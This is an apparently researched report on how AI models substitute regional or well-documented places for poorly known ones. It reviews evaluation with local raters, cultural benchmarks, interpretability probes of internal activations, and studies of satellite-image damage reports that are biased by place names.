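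Locals more often accepted pictures with few distinguishing features, such as a plain bag or a car on an ordinary street. This is reasonable, since most cars are on ordinary streets, but it means residents can rate generic images highly even when the model has no information about their town. That might be why paths and districts in Blacksburg scored about as well as those in the big cities.

Comparing insiders' judgments with outsiders' helps to find clichés, which outsiders accept and insiders reject. Regional substitutions should follow the same pattern. A visitor from another continent might accept Hindi writing on a street in Dhaka, while any resident would object. Asking both groups separates plausible errors from obvious ones, but it doesn't show whether the model overused a true feature or took a false one from a nearby region.

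Raters from a region may also not know the particular place an image is meant to show. Hall and colleagues' "Africa" covers a whole continent, and raters sometimes disagreed about whether real photographs from their own region showed a cooking pot. A person from Munich knows what German towns look like, but may not know what stone the churches of a small town near Hamburg are made of. Such a rater could judge local details using much the same regional prior as the model.

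### How many raters a picture needs

Raters from the same country often disagree. Researchers commonly measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Nayak and colleagues report 0.32 for how well a picture matched its prompt, 0.28 for its quality and 0.36 for the overall score. For the Disegno ratings, alpha was between 0.20 and 0.29. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.67 before researchers draw firm conclusions.

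Averaging helps. If alpha is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the pictures and not from the raters, then the average of *n* raters has a reliability of

*n* × alpha / (1 + (*n* − 1) × alpha)

With an alpha of 0.32, three raters together give a reliability of about 0.59. Reaching 0.8 takes nine raters, or 16 if alpha is 0.20. Averages over hundreds of pictures are more stable, so these studies' overall findings are more trustworthy than their ratings of any one picture. But a researcher who wants to know whether a building in one picture came from the next town needs more than three raters, who might be hard to find in a village of 500 people.

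Basu and colleagues had about 20 raters per country and used a simpler measure of agreement, the share of raters who picked the most popular of the five scores. It was 81% for flags and 41% for kitchens. They compare these figures with 20%, the share each score would get if people answered at random. That baseline is too low, because with 20 people answering at random, the most popular score would get nearly a third of the answers. Agreement about kitchens was therefore only a little better than chance, perhaps because kitchens differ so much within a country.

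Disagreement among raters can contain useful information as well as noise. Nayak and colleagues point out that a varied group of raters will naturally agree less than a small, similar one. If people from one province accept a picture of a wedding and people from another reject it, the model may have used the first province's customs to represent the whole country. Averaging the ratings would hide this, and Hall and colleagues advise against reducing such judgements to a majority vote.

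### Asking where the wrong feature comes from

In most of these studies, people rated how good a picture was, and a low rating doesn't show where the wrong feature came from. Hall and colleagues asked which regions an object could come from, which comes closer to showing this, but regions such as Africa or Southeast Asia are far too broad to separate countries like Bangladesh and India.

Researchers could ask residents four things about each picture of their town:

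1. Which parts of the picture are wrong for this place?
2. What should be there instead?
3. Where would you expect to see the wrong part: in one of these nearby places, in one of these distant ones, almost anywhere, or nowhere?
4. How sure are you, and did you look anything up?

The second question separates a missing local detail from a general dislike of the picture. The third distinguishes between the possible sources. Suppose a picture of Virginia Tech showed red brick and white columns. If residents said these belonged at the University of Virginia in Charlottesville, which is older and more famous, that would point to regional substitution. If they said the building could be on any American campus, it would be filler. The fourth question matters because some of Hall and colleagues' raters checked their guesses with Google's image search, which tends to show the best-documented places.

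The list of places in the third question needs a control, a similar place outside the region. For Sydney, Nova Scotia, the list might pair Halifax with Victoria, British Columbia, which is also a coastal provincial capital but is at the other end of Canada. If residents matched 40 of 100 wrong features to Halifax and 10 to Victoria, the difference of 30 would be an estimate of how many features the model borrowed from the region. If the two counts were equal, the model would only be drawing Canadian coastal towns in general.

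Mixing in unlabeled real photographs of Sydney, Halifax and Victoria would show how well the raters can tell the places apart. Raters who expect the model to copy Halifax may see Halifax in images of other places, and the photographs would show how often they make that mistake. Given the results in Blacksburg, it would also help to record how long each rater has lived in the town.

Residents can only name places they know, so researchers could also show the pictures to people in Halifax, without saying which town the prompt named, and ask whether anything in them looks like home. If a lighthouse on bare granite came from Peggy's Cove, people who live near there should be the most likely to recognise it.

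## Questions written with local people, and where wrong answers point

A Bangladeshi who sees Hindi in a generated street scene can tell that the mistake points to India, but researchers can't show every output to a resident. Question sets written with local people make it easier to check which place a wrong answer matches. If people in 16 places have answered the same question, a researcher can compare a model's wrong answer about one place with the answers from the other 15. Many papers, however, report only the number of wrong answers.

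### Building a question set

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected questions and answers about everyday life in 13 countries and three regions: West Java in Indonesia, Assam in India and northern Nigeria. At least two people from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects, including food, sport and family life. The researchers told them to avoid stereotypes and questions with only two possible answers, then removed duplicates and any question that made sense for only one country. This left 500 templates, such as one asking for a common snack for preschool children in "your country". The researchers then replaced "your country" with the name of each place.

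Dropping questions that suit only one country makes comparison possible, but it also removes much of the local knowledge this report is about. A question about Hokie Stone would have been dropped, because nobody outside Blacksburg could answer it. BLEnd instead covers ordinary things that every place has its own version of.

The respondents were native speakers of the local language who came from the place, and nearly all had lived there for more than half their lives. For eight countries, the researchers recruited between 40 and 119 people each through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. For each of the other eight places, including both Koreas and Ethiopia, they recruited five people directly, so the same five supplied almost every answer. Three of the five North Koreans had lived in the country for less than half their lives.

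Each person gave up to three short answers or said that they didn't know, and the researchers aimed for five people's answers to each question. One or two reviewers from the place then removed nonsensical answers, merged different wordings of the same answer and counted the votes. The most popular answer to a question averaged 3.16 votes out of five, from 2.78 in northern Nigeria to 3.50 in South Korea. All five Azerbaijanis named doner kebab as a popular street food, while in Britain kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips got two votes each.

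### Marking when several answers are right

Myung and colleagues use a program that reduces words to their basic forms and marks a model's reply correct if it contains any answer that any of the five people gave. A model's score for a place is the percentage of questions it gets right, leaving out those that three or more of the five people couldn't answer.

One vote out of five is therefore enough, which makes the test easier for places with longer lists of answers. The average question had 4.38 answers for the United States and 2.55 for Ethiopia. List length can't explain much of the difference in scores, though, because Assam had the longest lists, at 4.65, and models did poorly there.

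GPT-4, the best model overall in 2024, scored 83% on questions about the United States and 26% on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. It scored 46% on the Ethiopian questions in English, so about a third of the gap comes from the language. The two Koreas are a cleaner comparison because both sets of questions were in Korean. GPT-4 scored 81% on South Korea and 49% on North Korea.

Local people accepted some of the answers that the program marked wrong. Myung and colleagues had reviewers look at 120 of the GPT-4 answers marked wrong for each place. An answer that suited the general population received full credit, and one that suited only some situations received half. These answers received an average of 52% credit across the 16 places, with 83% for the United Kingdom and 28% for Ethiopia. If those samples are typical, GPT-4's true scores were about 97% for the United Kingdom and 47%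 for Ethiopia. The gap is still wide, but researchers need to check that an answer is wrong before asking where it came from.

The project also has a multiple-choice version in English. The right option is the answer with the most votes, and the three wrong options are mostly answers that people in other places gave to the same question. Models scored higher in this format. GPT-4 got 67% for Ethiopia and 79% for North Korea.

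### Photographs, trick questions and two-way choices

Other question sets written with local people make different compromises. *CVQA*, by Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024), asks questions in 31 languages about real photographs from 30 countries, according to *World in a Frame* by Kim, Park and colleagues (2025). Photographs reduce the advantage of places that people write about a lot, but a model may answer from what is visible without knowing anything about the country.

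*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions about 45 regions. People wrote the questions with an AI system's help and revised them to make them harder for models, and five others checked each question. In the hardest version, the best model got about 61% right and people got about 92%. Because the writers were trying to find questions that models get wrong, these scores are weak evidence of how often a model fails on an ordinary question.

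*Global PIQA* (2025) has the widest coverage. More than 300 researchers from 65 countries wrote practical questions in 116 language varieties, and many involve local food or customs. Each question comes with two solutions, so guessing gets half of them right. The leading models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in some little-documented languages. Each question has only one wrong solution, which needn't come from another place, so the errors don't show whether models fill gaps in local knowledge with regional features.

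### What local reviewers saw in the wrong answers

The reviewers who checked GPT-4's answers for Myung and colleagues also noted what was wrong with them. One category was answers given from a different country's point of view, which is the first part of the test for regional substitution. These were most common for Azerbaijan (16 of 120 answers) and North Korea (15). Most of the North Korean cases reflected South Korea. Many of the Azerbaijani cases reflected other countries in the Caucasus, and GPT-4 sometimes replied in Turkish.

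North Korea fits the theory well, since South Korea is next door, shares the language and is far better documented. The Azerbaijani cases are less clear. Georgia and Armenia are nearby, but they aren't obviously better documented than Azerbaijan, so the theory doesn't explain why models would borrow features from them.

Reviewers found borrowing of this kind less often than stereotypes or nonsense. Averaged over the 16 places, they judged that about 6% of the answers they checked took another country's point of view, about 12% were stereotypical and about 13% were nonsensical. They rated nearly half of the answers for Ethiopia stereotypical. For West Java, GPT-4 often answered food questions with seblak, a famous local dish, regardless of what was asked. It also invented a basketball star for Azerbaijan, "Ruslan Cfrov".

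For North Korea, GPT-4 got about half the questions wrong, and one in eight of those wrong answers reflected another country's view. That is about six in every 100 answers, compared with a 32-point gap between GPT-4's scores for the two Koreas. Reviewers also flagged 18% of the North Korean answers as unnatural because they used words that only South Koreans use. These answers substituted a neighbouring country's vocabulary, even where the facts may be right.

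These rates may be too low for places that closely resemble their neighbours. Only two of the 120 answers for West Java reflected another country's view. But people in West Java and in Indonesia as a whole gave the most similar answers of any pair in the set, so a reviewer would have had little reason to object to a general Indonesian answer.

### When the model has to name the place

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, reversed the questions. They took 313 of the 500 templates, those whose answers can be drawn, and made three versions of each. The first asks, for example, for the most popular summer sport in Ethiopia and offers four sports. The second asks where running is the most popular summer sport and offers four places. The third is the same as the second, but with a generated picture in place of the word "running".

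They tested 12 models that accept both text and pictures, including GPT-4o. Averaged over the three versions, accuracy was 74% for the United States and about 47% for both North Korea and Algeria. Random guessing would score 25%. The most interesting result is the change in scores between the two text versions.

| Place | Choosing the item | Choosing the place | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
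| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | +12.5 |
| South Korea | 58.6% | 67.0% | +8.4 |
| Indonesia | 52.8% | 59.0% | +6.2 |
| Northern Nigeria | 44.4% | 48.3% | +3.9 |
| Azerbaijan | 54.1% | 43.5% | −10.7 |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | −14.0 |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | −14.0 |

The gap between the best and worst places grew from 22 points to 42. Tan and colleagues suggest that models fall back on well-documented places when they are unsure where an item comes from. The rise in the United States' score supports this as much as the fall in North Korea's, because a model that always chose the United States when it was an option would get every American question right without knowing anything. Northern Nigeria fits less well, since it is poorly documented but its score rose.

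The models seem to choose South Korea too often, which would explain its gain and part of North Korea's loss, but the paper doesn't report which wrong places they chose. This error can't explain all of North Korea's loss. Each question offers three wrong places out of a possible 15, so if the researchers drew them evenly, South Korea was an option in about one North Korean question in five. A model that picked it every time it was offered would lose about 10 points, and the actual loss was 14.

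Tan and colleagues found that models gave the same wrong answer to the text and picture versions of 8.1% of North Korean questions, compared with 2.0% of American ones. This gap reflects more errors about North Korea rather than more consistent ones, although Tan and colleagues take it as another sign of built-in bias, with uncertain models settling on the same well-documented place in both versions. Models got both versions wrong for 34% of the North Korean questions and 8% of the American ones, and the two wrong answers matched about a quarter of the time in each case. Someone choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

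The pictures raised accuracy from 52% to 70% on average, but they are a weak basis for studying regional features. The image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made all of them, and it may fill gaps in the same way as the models under test. Reviewers rejected 27 of a sample of 500, including a landscape meant to show Qabala, a town in Azerbaijan, that they found too generic. The reviewers were research assistants who looked up unfamiliar subjects online, so they may have missed errors that a resident would notice.

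### Dishes and the countries models give them

Kim and colleagues collected pictures of 247 dishes from 30 countries and replaced the backgrounds with plain white. They then asked ten models to name each dish and the country most closely associated with it, letting them answer freely. GPT-5 named the right country for 49% of the pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 46%. Both models date from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

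They also plotted the countries the models named against each dish's true country. Wrong answers tended to stay on the same continent, especially for Asian and European dishes. Models often gave India or China as the origin of African and Asian dishes, and the United States as the origin of European and North American ones. Staying on the same continent suggests a regional prior, while repeatedly naming these few countries looks more like a small set of defaults that varies by continent. A Nepali dish assigned to China fits both explanations because the two countries are neighbours, but a Kenyan dish assigned to China fits only the second.

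Some of these errors are doubtful because the country labels are questionable. The ten dishes labeled Kenyan include chapati, karaage and beignets. Chapati is everyday food in Kenya, but it came from India, and karaage is Japanese fried chicken. A model could reasonably answer "India" or "Japan" for these, but the answer would still count as placing an African dish in Asia. The list also assigns rendang, best known as Indonesian, to the Philippines and edikang ikong, a Nigerian soup, to Germany.

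The same models did much better on 219 dishes cropped from real photographs. GPT-5 named the right country for 88% of them. Those photographs covered only ten countries, and the dishes were probably better known.

Kim and colleagues then placed the dishes in front of streets and landmarks from around the world. The models' average accuracy in naming the country fell from 26% to 12%. Across all the pictures with a second dish or a background, about 15% of answers moved to the country of the added item, and another 12% moved to a different country on the same continent as that item. For instance, a model could answer "Italy" for a Thai dish in front of a Parisian street, which matches neither the food nor the street. Such answers come close to showing a regional prior, but some of these shifts would happen by chance because France and Italy are common answers anyway.

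### Separating neighbours from a default

A confusion table can distinguish these explanations. Each row is the place a question asks about, and each column is the place a wrong answer belongs to. The invented example below has 100 wrong answers about each of three less-documented countries. It assumes that these answers can come from only four better-documented countries. Of the training documents about those four, 40% concern the United States, 30% Brazil, 15% Thailand, and 15% Morocco.

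| Question about | Morocco | Thailand | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 25 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Laos | 5 | 25 | 10 | 60 |
| Bolivia | 5 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| Expected from representation alone | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 |

Only a pull towards particular places makes the three rows differ. If representation alone decided the errors, all three would match the last one. A model with a global default and no regional prior would also produce three identical rows, but with an even larger share for the United States.

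Reading down a column shows whether wrong answers are pulled towards neighbours. Brazil is the wrong answer 30 times when the question is about Bolivia and 10 times when it is about Tunisia or Laos. Brazil is equally famous in all three cases, so the difference of 20 must come from its relation to Bolivia. Someone who looked only at the Bolivian row would miss this, because 30 is exactly what Brazil's share of the documents predicts. The most common error in that row is the United States, so they might even conclude that the model doesn't borrow from the region at all.

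The United States receives 60 wrong answers in every row, 20 more than its share of the documents would predict. This is weaker evidence for a global default, because errors needn't be proportional to document counts. If a model expected the four countries in proportion to their documents and the program sampled at a temperature of 1/3, the United States would get about 65% of the answers even with no special preference for it. Myung and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0, which makes this effect stronger. A low temperature can only exaggerate an existing difference between rows.

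A table like this needs many errors, and reviewers found only 15 or 16 borrowed answers each for North Korea and Azerbaijan, too few to spread over several columns. It also needs distant places for comparison. About a dozen of the countries in the dish study are in Asia, so a wrong answer about an Asian dish, chosen at random from the other countries on the list, would name another Asian country more than a third of the time.

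If India and China attracted a larger share of errors from Asia than from Africa, that would be evidence of a regional prior on top of a default. According to Kim and colleagues' written description, both countries attract errors from both continents. Their grids contain the information needed to compare the shares, but show it in shades of colour without numbers.

### How the answer options shape the errors

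The wrong options in BLEnD's multiple-choice test are mostly other places' answers, so a model that would have written "rice" has to choose something from Greece or Mexico. This makes a generic answer look like borrowing from another place. The test also has no "I don't know" option and no answers from countries outside its set of 16.

The way the options were chosen also makes regional substitution harder to detect. To avoid offering two right answers, Myung and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each candidate with the answers from the place in question and discard any that meant the same thing. This is sensible for scoring, but it probably removes neighbours' answers most often, because neighbours share more answers than distant places do. A model might have a strong tendency to give South Korean answers to questions about North Korea but rarely be offered them as options.

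Free answers avoid these problems but are harder to classify. All five Azerbaijanis gave doner kebab as their street food, and doner is Turkish in origin. A model that knew nothing about Azerbaijan and answered as if for Turkey would get full marks. A reasonable answer can also count as an error. One question from Tan and colleagues asks where skiing is the most popular winter sport and offers the United Kingdom, Assam, the United States and North Korea. The expected answer is the United Kingdom, because British people had named skiing. Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose the United States both times. Tan and colleagues present this as an example of systematic bias, but many people would have made the same choice.

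Country labels also hide differences between towns. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that the people who answered for a country sometimes came from the same area, and some groups were all one gender (the five Ethiopians were men and the five people from Assam were women). If most respondents lived in one city, that city's habits became the national answer, and a model that correctly described another town would lose marks. None of the questions is about a particular town, so these sets can show whether a model gives South Korean answers for North Korea, but not whether it gives Halifax answers for Sydney. LocalBench, a set of questions about US counties, comes closer to that scale.

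### Which wrong answers are available

None of these three papers reports everything needed to test for regional substitution. Myung and colleagues give the kinds of wrong answers for each place but don't count the countries those answers came from. Tan and colleagues report how often the models' errors matched across text and pictures but not which places the models chose. Only Kim and colleagues show which places the errors point to, in coloured grids.

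However, Myung and colleagues have released the local people's answers from all 16 places with vote counts, along with programs that put the questions to a model and save every reply. A researcher could use these to run the missing analysis on a current model, checking each reply that local people reject for a match in the other 15 places' lists. If wrong answers about North Korea matched the South Korean list much more often than the Spanish one, and wrong answers about Mexico didn't, that would be a sign of regional substitution. The comparison with Mexico matters because South Korea's list might match more wrong answers than Spain's whichever country the question is about.

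BLEnD suits this test better for some places than others. It includes a better-documented neighbour or parent country for both North Korea and West Java. Its only African places are Algeria, Ethiopia and northern Nigeria, which are far apart, so an Algerian question answered with a Moroccan custom would match nothing on the lists. Adding Morocco, Kenya and southern Nigeria would allow the same test in Africa. *CulTrace* also used BLEnD's questions in its experiments on model internals.

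## What a place name does inside a model

When a model answers a question about Algeria with a Moroccan custom, we can't tell from the answer alone how the model arrived at it. With open models, researchers can also examine the computation that produced the answer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and Llama-8b, a small open model from Meta, has 32 of them. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which the next layer revises. If a model falls back on a region when it knows little about a country, signs of the region might appear in the activations before any sign of the country.

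### Putting activations into words

Nobody can read such a list directly, so in *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) trained other models, called decoders, to describe activations in plain English. They call the method CulTrace.

Each decoder starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target model. It trains on LatentQA, a collection of examples described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals. A commercial language model writes prompts that give the target model a goal or persona, along with questions and answers about that goal or persona. The target model processes each prompt, and the decoder learns to answer the questions correctly from the resulting activations, without access to the prompt.

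Yu and colleagues trained 102 decoders, one for each layer of Llama-8b, Ministral-8b and gemma-4b. They used 4,020 of BLEnD's everyday questions, covering ten countries, and 1,916 questions made from CANDLE, a large collection of statements about cultures. The CANDLE questions also cover ten countries, with Brazil, Peru and Nepal in place of Algeria, Ethiopia and Azerbaijan.

Each prompt ended with an instruction to answer in a single term and then explain. Yu and colleagues decoded only the activations at that instruction, because a decoder that received the question's activations could answer the question itself. Another language model labelled each of the decoder's descriptions by whether it named the right culture, a nearby or related one, or an unrelated one. In a sample of 100 descriptions, its culture labels matched the human labels in 99% of the cases where two annotators agreed.

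### From the region to the country

The descriptions followed a rough order, with the topic of the question appearing early, then a culture, then an answer. Nearby and unrelated cultures usually appeared in earlier layers than the right one. The table shows the results for Llama-8b on seven of the BLEnD countries.

| Questions about | Average layer where the right country first appears | Commonest wrong names, in order |
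|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | Japan, Asia, Australia, US, South Korea |
| United States | 13.2 | Japan, "Western", UK, China, Canada |
| South Korea | 15.5 | Japan, US, Asia, China, Australia |
| Iran | 16.5 | Japan, Middle East, Turkey, US, China |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | Japan, Africa, South Africa, Kenya, US |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | Japan, Russia, Turkey, Kazakhstan, Caucasus |
| Algeria | 21.9 | Japan, North Africa, France, Morocco, Middle East |

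Less-documented countries emerged later in the model. China emerged about 40% of the way through and Algeria about two-thirds. In all three models, China and the United States were the first two countries to emerge, Azerbaijan was second to last, and Algeria was last. The order in between was less stable, with Indonesia fifth in Llama-8b and eighth in Ministral-8b.

This suggests how regional substitution could happen. If the later layers start forming an answer before the country is clear, that answer can be based only on "North Africa". One test would be whether the model gives Moroccan or French answers mainly to the questions where Algeria appeared late or not at all.

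Japan is the top wrong name for every country tested, including the United States, so it can't be a regional error. North Africa and Morocco appear only for Algeria, and Russia, Kazakhstan and the Caucasus only for Azerbaijan, so those names must depend on something specific to the question. France appears for Algeria, which it ruled until 1962, so shared history in text may matter as well as distance. Azerbaijan's list includes Russia and Turkey but not its smaller neighbours Georgia and Armenia, as the theory would predict.

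The first version of the paper, which used a different decoding method, had one contrary result. Yu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included answers from the same region or from well-documented countries. Models that answered wrongly tended to choose these options, but less so for little-documented cultures. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models knew too little about those cultures to confuse them with others. Regional substitution may therefore be most common when a model knows enough to place a country in its region but not enough to distinguish it from others there.

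### What a decoder's words can prove

A decoder is itself a language model, so its answers may draw on its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such decoders report information from the target model or from themselves. They trained decoders on LatentQA for Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B and asked for facts such as a country's currency. The Llama decoder got 64% right, as did an ordinary copy of Llama that received only the text, without activations.

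They then taught a target model facts about invented people. When each person's traits fitted what the name suggested, the decoder gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the traits so that the name no longer indicated the country, accuracy fell to 3%, which shows that the decoder had mostly been guessing from the name. It got nothing right for people whose traits were themselves invented.

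CulTrace's descriptions could contain similar guesses. Ministral-8b's decoders gave "Inuit" as the most common wrong culture for nine of the ten countries, including Greece and Iran. In gemma-4b, "Maasai" was among the five most common wrong cultures for all ten. Neither people is especially well documented, so these don't look like defaults learned from sheer volume of text. Decoders may write these names when the activation contains little information. Llama-8b's mentions of Japan could have the same cause.

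Correct country names are better evidence, because a decoder with no information about the country couldn't name Spain for Spanish questions and China for Chinese ones much more often than chance. The decoders' accuracy on a separate test of simple facts varied by less than three percentage points from layer to layer, so later naming probably also reflects the target model rather than weak decoders at some layers.

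The regional names fall in between. They vary with the question, so the activations must contain some information about the place. But an activation might convey only "somewhere in North Africa", and the decoder might supply "Morocco". Since the decoder is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-8b, this would still show a version of the model naming a better-known neighbour when it had only vague information about the place. It wouldn't show that the original model represented Morocco when it answered.

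A decoder's answer also doesn't show how reliable it is. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked similar decoders to find a secret word that a model had learned but never wrote. The decoders' numerical confidence ratings were useless. In one example, a decoder gave 100% to both a right and a wrong answer. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was far more informative, at 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Repeated sampling could also show which of CulTrace's regional names are stable. As *Activation Oracles* (2025) points out, researchers had tested earlier LatentQA decoders only on tasks close to their training, and questions about national customs are some way from goals and personas.

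### Features that neighbours share

Another method starts by looking for patterns in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation down into a few active "features" out of many thousands, most of which respond to one recognisable theme. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features in two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B that helped distinguish between statements about 22 countries.

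Some features responded to only one country, and others were shared by neighbours. East Asian countries shared features for Asian ethnicity and for places in China, and Mediterranean countries shared one for olives and olive oil. Most countries shared a feature for tea. These three groups roughly correspond to place-specific detail, regional features and generic filler. The features for places in China suggest that one large country supplies much of what the models treat as East Asian.

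Khanuja and colleagues also used these features to change what the models wrote. They calculated the difference between a country's average pattern and that of the other countries, then added it to the activations while the model was writing. Two language models compared the steered text from Gemma-2-9B with text from a prompt that simply named the country. They preferred the steered text for cultural faithfulness in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text in 24%. On the rarity of cultural references, the steered text won 53% of comparisons and lost 17%. Like the method that reversed knowledge overshadowing, steering adds no information, so the model must already have learned some of the detail.

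All 22 countries had at least 500 statements in CANDLE, though, and none was as poorly documented as Azerbaijan. GPT-4.1 wrote about half the statements in the study, and the names of the features come from automated explanations. The results suggest that prompting leaves some knowledge unused for countries like Greece and Thailand, but they can't show how much a model knows about a small town.

### The default that a country name has to overcome

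Japan also turns up in models' ordinary answers. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to choose a place themselves and answer briefly. Between 43% and 78% of the references were to countries where the language of the question is official. Among the other references, Japan ranked first or tied for first in six models, and the United States ranked first in the other two.

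The question allows any place, so an answer about Japan isn't an error. The study shows which places models default to when nothing in the prompt suggests another. Low-resource languages such as Assamese and Sundanese produced the fewest foreign references, so a local language can itself work as a place cue.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared models before and after fine-tuning, in English only. References became more concentrated after fine-tuning in 11 of 12 models, although most models named more countries overall. In the OLMo models, whose developers release the intermediate stages, most of the change came during training on example answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that hasn't been fine-tuned has to be given a sentence to complete instead of an instruction. But it suggests that part of a global default comes from fine-tuning.

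*The Culture Within* found a different default. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B on questions about how to behave, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present, and measured how far naming each of 75 countries moved the activation at the point where the answer begins. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, and the other English-speaking countries also moved it less than most. The further a country's name moved the activation, the more it improved the answers, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 that were only slightly weaker without the English-speaking countries.

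This measurement doesn't use a decoder, so a decoder's guesses can't affect it. Naming the country also cut the gap in correct answers between English-speaking and other countries from more than 20 points to between 6.9 and 8.7, so the country name mostly, but not completely, overcomes the default.

The same model may default to Japan for one question and to the United States for another. Asked to pick a culture to talk about, it may name Japan because so much writing presents Japanese culture as distinctive. Asked how a host should behave, with no country given, it may give American advice because much English text describes American manners without labeling them American. Khanuja and colleagues found that about 60% of creative writing without a country cue was closest to the United States or the United Kingdom.

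### Knowledge that a stated claim displaces

The same study shows that a model can fail to apply a local custom it has learned when the prompt misstates that custom. *The Culture Within* gave the models a country and a false statement about its customs, for instance that Indonesians open presents immediately. Llama and Gemma gave the documented advice only 18% and 16% of the time, and Qwen 43%. All three did worse than when the prompt contained no cultural information.

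The researchers then blocked the parts of Llama and Gemma that carry information from the false statement to the answer. On questions the models had answered correctly from the country name alone, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 88.9% in Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% in Gemma. Accuracy rose much less on questions they had got wrong from the name alone. The models still had the knowledge, but the false statement had kept them from using it. Most of the false statement's influence passed through a few middle layers, 12 to 15 in Llama, at about the depth where CulTrace first finds the better-documented countries.

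How the prompt presented the claim mattered more than whether it was true. The models followed it more when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs and resisted it when the prompt attributed it to hearsay. Fine-tuning on the right customs improved answers when the prompt gave only the country name, but made the models even more willing to accept false claims. Adding training examples that correct a false claim raised the share of right answers to prompts with false claims to between 85% and 93%, including for countries absent from the training. The added examples lowered the share by five to seven points when the stated custom was true.

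### One picture, different place names

In that experiment, words in the prompt overrode the model's memory, but in a study of satellite images, memory overrode what the images showed. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that accept both images and text, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They used pairs of images from 43 disasters, one taken before the event, with every building intact, and one taken afterwards. They asked whether each image showed buildings that a disaster had damaged, and changed only the sentence before the question. That sentence might read "This is a satellite image of the port of Beirut, Lebanon," but it never mentioned a disaster.

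| Place in the sentence | Damage reported where buildings were intact | Damage reported where buildings were damaged |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| Control place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| Site of another disaster | 8.7% | 65.4% |
| The true disaster site | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| The true site, with the month of the disaster | 21.6% | about 77% |

Naming the true site made the models report more damage in both kinds of image, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. False reports rose most for south-western Haiti, by 28.6 points, and for Beirut, by 25.9. Naming a control place, such as Kofu in Japan, made the models report less damage, so they missed more of the real damage. The control names were false, and the mismatch between name and image could reasonably have lowered the models' reports of damage. Even so, models may also miss damage when a disaster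 strikes a town with no famous disaster in its past.

Chen and colleagues tested each part of the cue separately. The country, the coordinates or the date alone changed false reports by less than two points. The place name raised them by 6.5 points, and the name of the event, such as "2020 Beirut explosion", raised them by 14.2. The models were therefore drawing on what they had learned about a particular event, not just a general impression of Lebanon.

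Other results support this. The effect correlated at 0.55 with the models' knowledge of the disaster. In open models, naming the sites of recent disasters that they didn't recognise produced no rise. The effect was also larger in bigger models, rising by 11 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and in languages with large Wikipedias. Better knowledge of places made this error worse, whereas it should make regional substitution rarer.

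Ten open models still encoded what the picture showed when the prompt included a place name, since a simple classifier could separate damaged from intact areas equally well from their activations with and without the name. In the nine models where the name increased false reports, preventing every later part of the prompt from accessing the name and date cut false reports from 32.8% to 11.3%. The name had its effect mainly in the middle layers, as the false customs did.

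### Expectation against evidence

Chen's result is the reverse of borrowing from a region. A model that draws a lighthouse for Sydney, Nova Scotia, uses general associations because it lacks specific ones. A model that reports ruins in a picture of an undamaged Beirut applies a specific association where it doesn't belong. In both cases, the output follows learned associations rather than evidence about the place, which was scarce in the training data for Sydney but present in the prompt for Beirut.

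The shrinkage formula shows why the second case is worse. A good estimator relies less on its expectation as the evidence improves. The models did use the evidence, since they predicted damage at the named site and date in 80.3% of responses without an image and in 23.9% with an intact picture. But when Chen and colleagues gave them pictures from both before and after the disaster, the effect of the place name tripled to 16.9 points, even though the extra picture should have made it easier to see that nothing had changed.

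One part of the study does resemble a regional prior, with the models applying expectations about a whole country to a few streets. Chen and colleagues showed models 204 pictures of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries, without place names, and asked separately where each picture came from and whether it showed damage. When open models mistook a country without a recent war for one with a recent war, they reported damage in 19.3% of cases, compared with 6.9% when they mistook it for another peaceful country. Ukraine made up more than half of the wrong guesses of a country with a recent war, even for pictures from Canada. Naming a country also had a larger effect here. In open models, naming a peaceful country cut false reports of damage from 12.8% to 3.3%, and naming a different country with a recent war raised them to 15.0%.

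### Safeguards and their costs

False reports could send rescuers to the wrong place. In a simulation, models had to send a team to either an intact or a damaged site. They chose the intact site 10.6 points more often when it had the name of a disaster site and the damaged one had a control name than when the names were swapped. Chen and colleagues therefore tried common safeguards against the increase in false reports caused by naming the place and date, which was 14.5 points in this test.

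| Safeguard | Rise in false reports that remained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to rely only on the image | 3.3 points | Models found 21.3 points less real damage |
| Withholding damage reports with stated confidence below 95 | 4.0 points | 20.8 points less real damage found, and 26.2% of cases unanswered |
| Withholding answers that change when the name is added | None, by design | 16.5% of cases unanswered |
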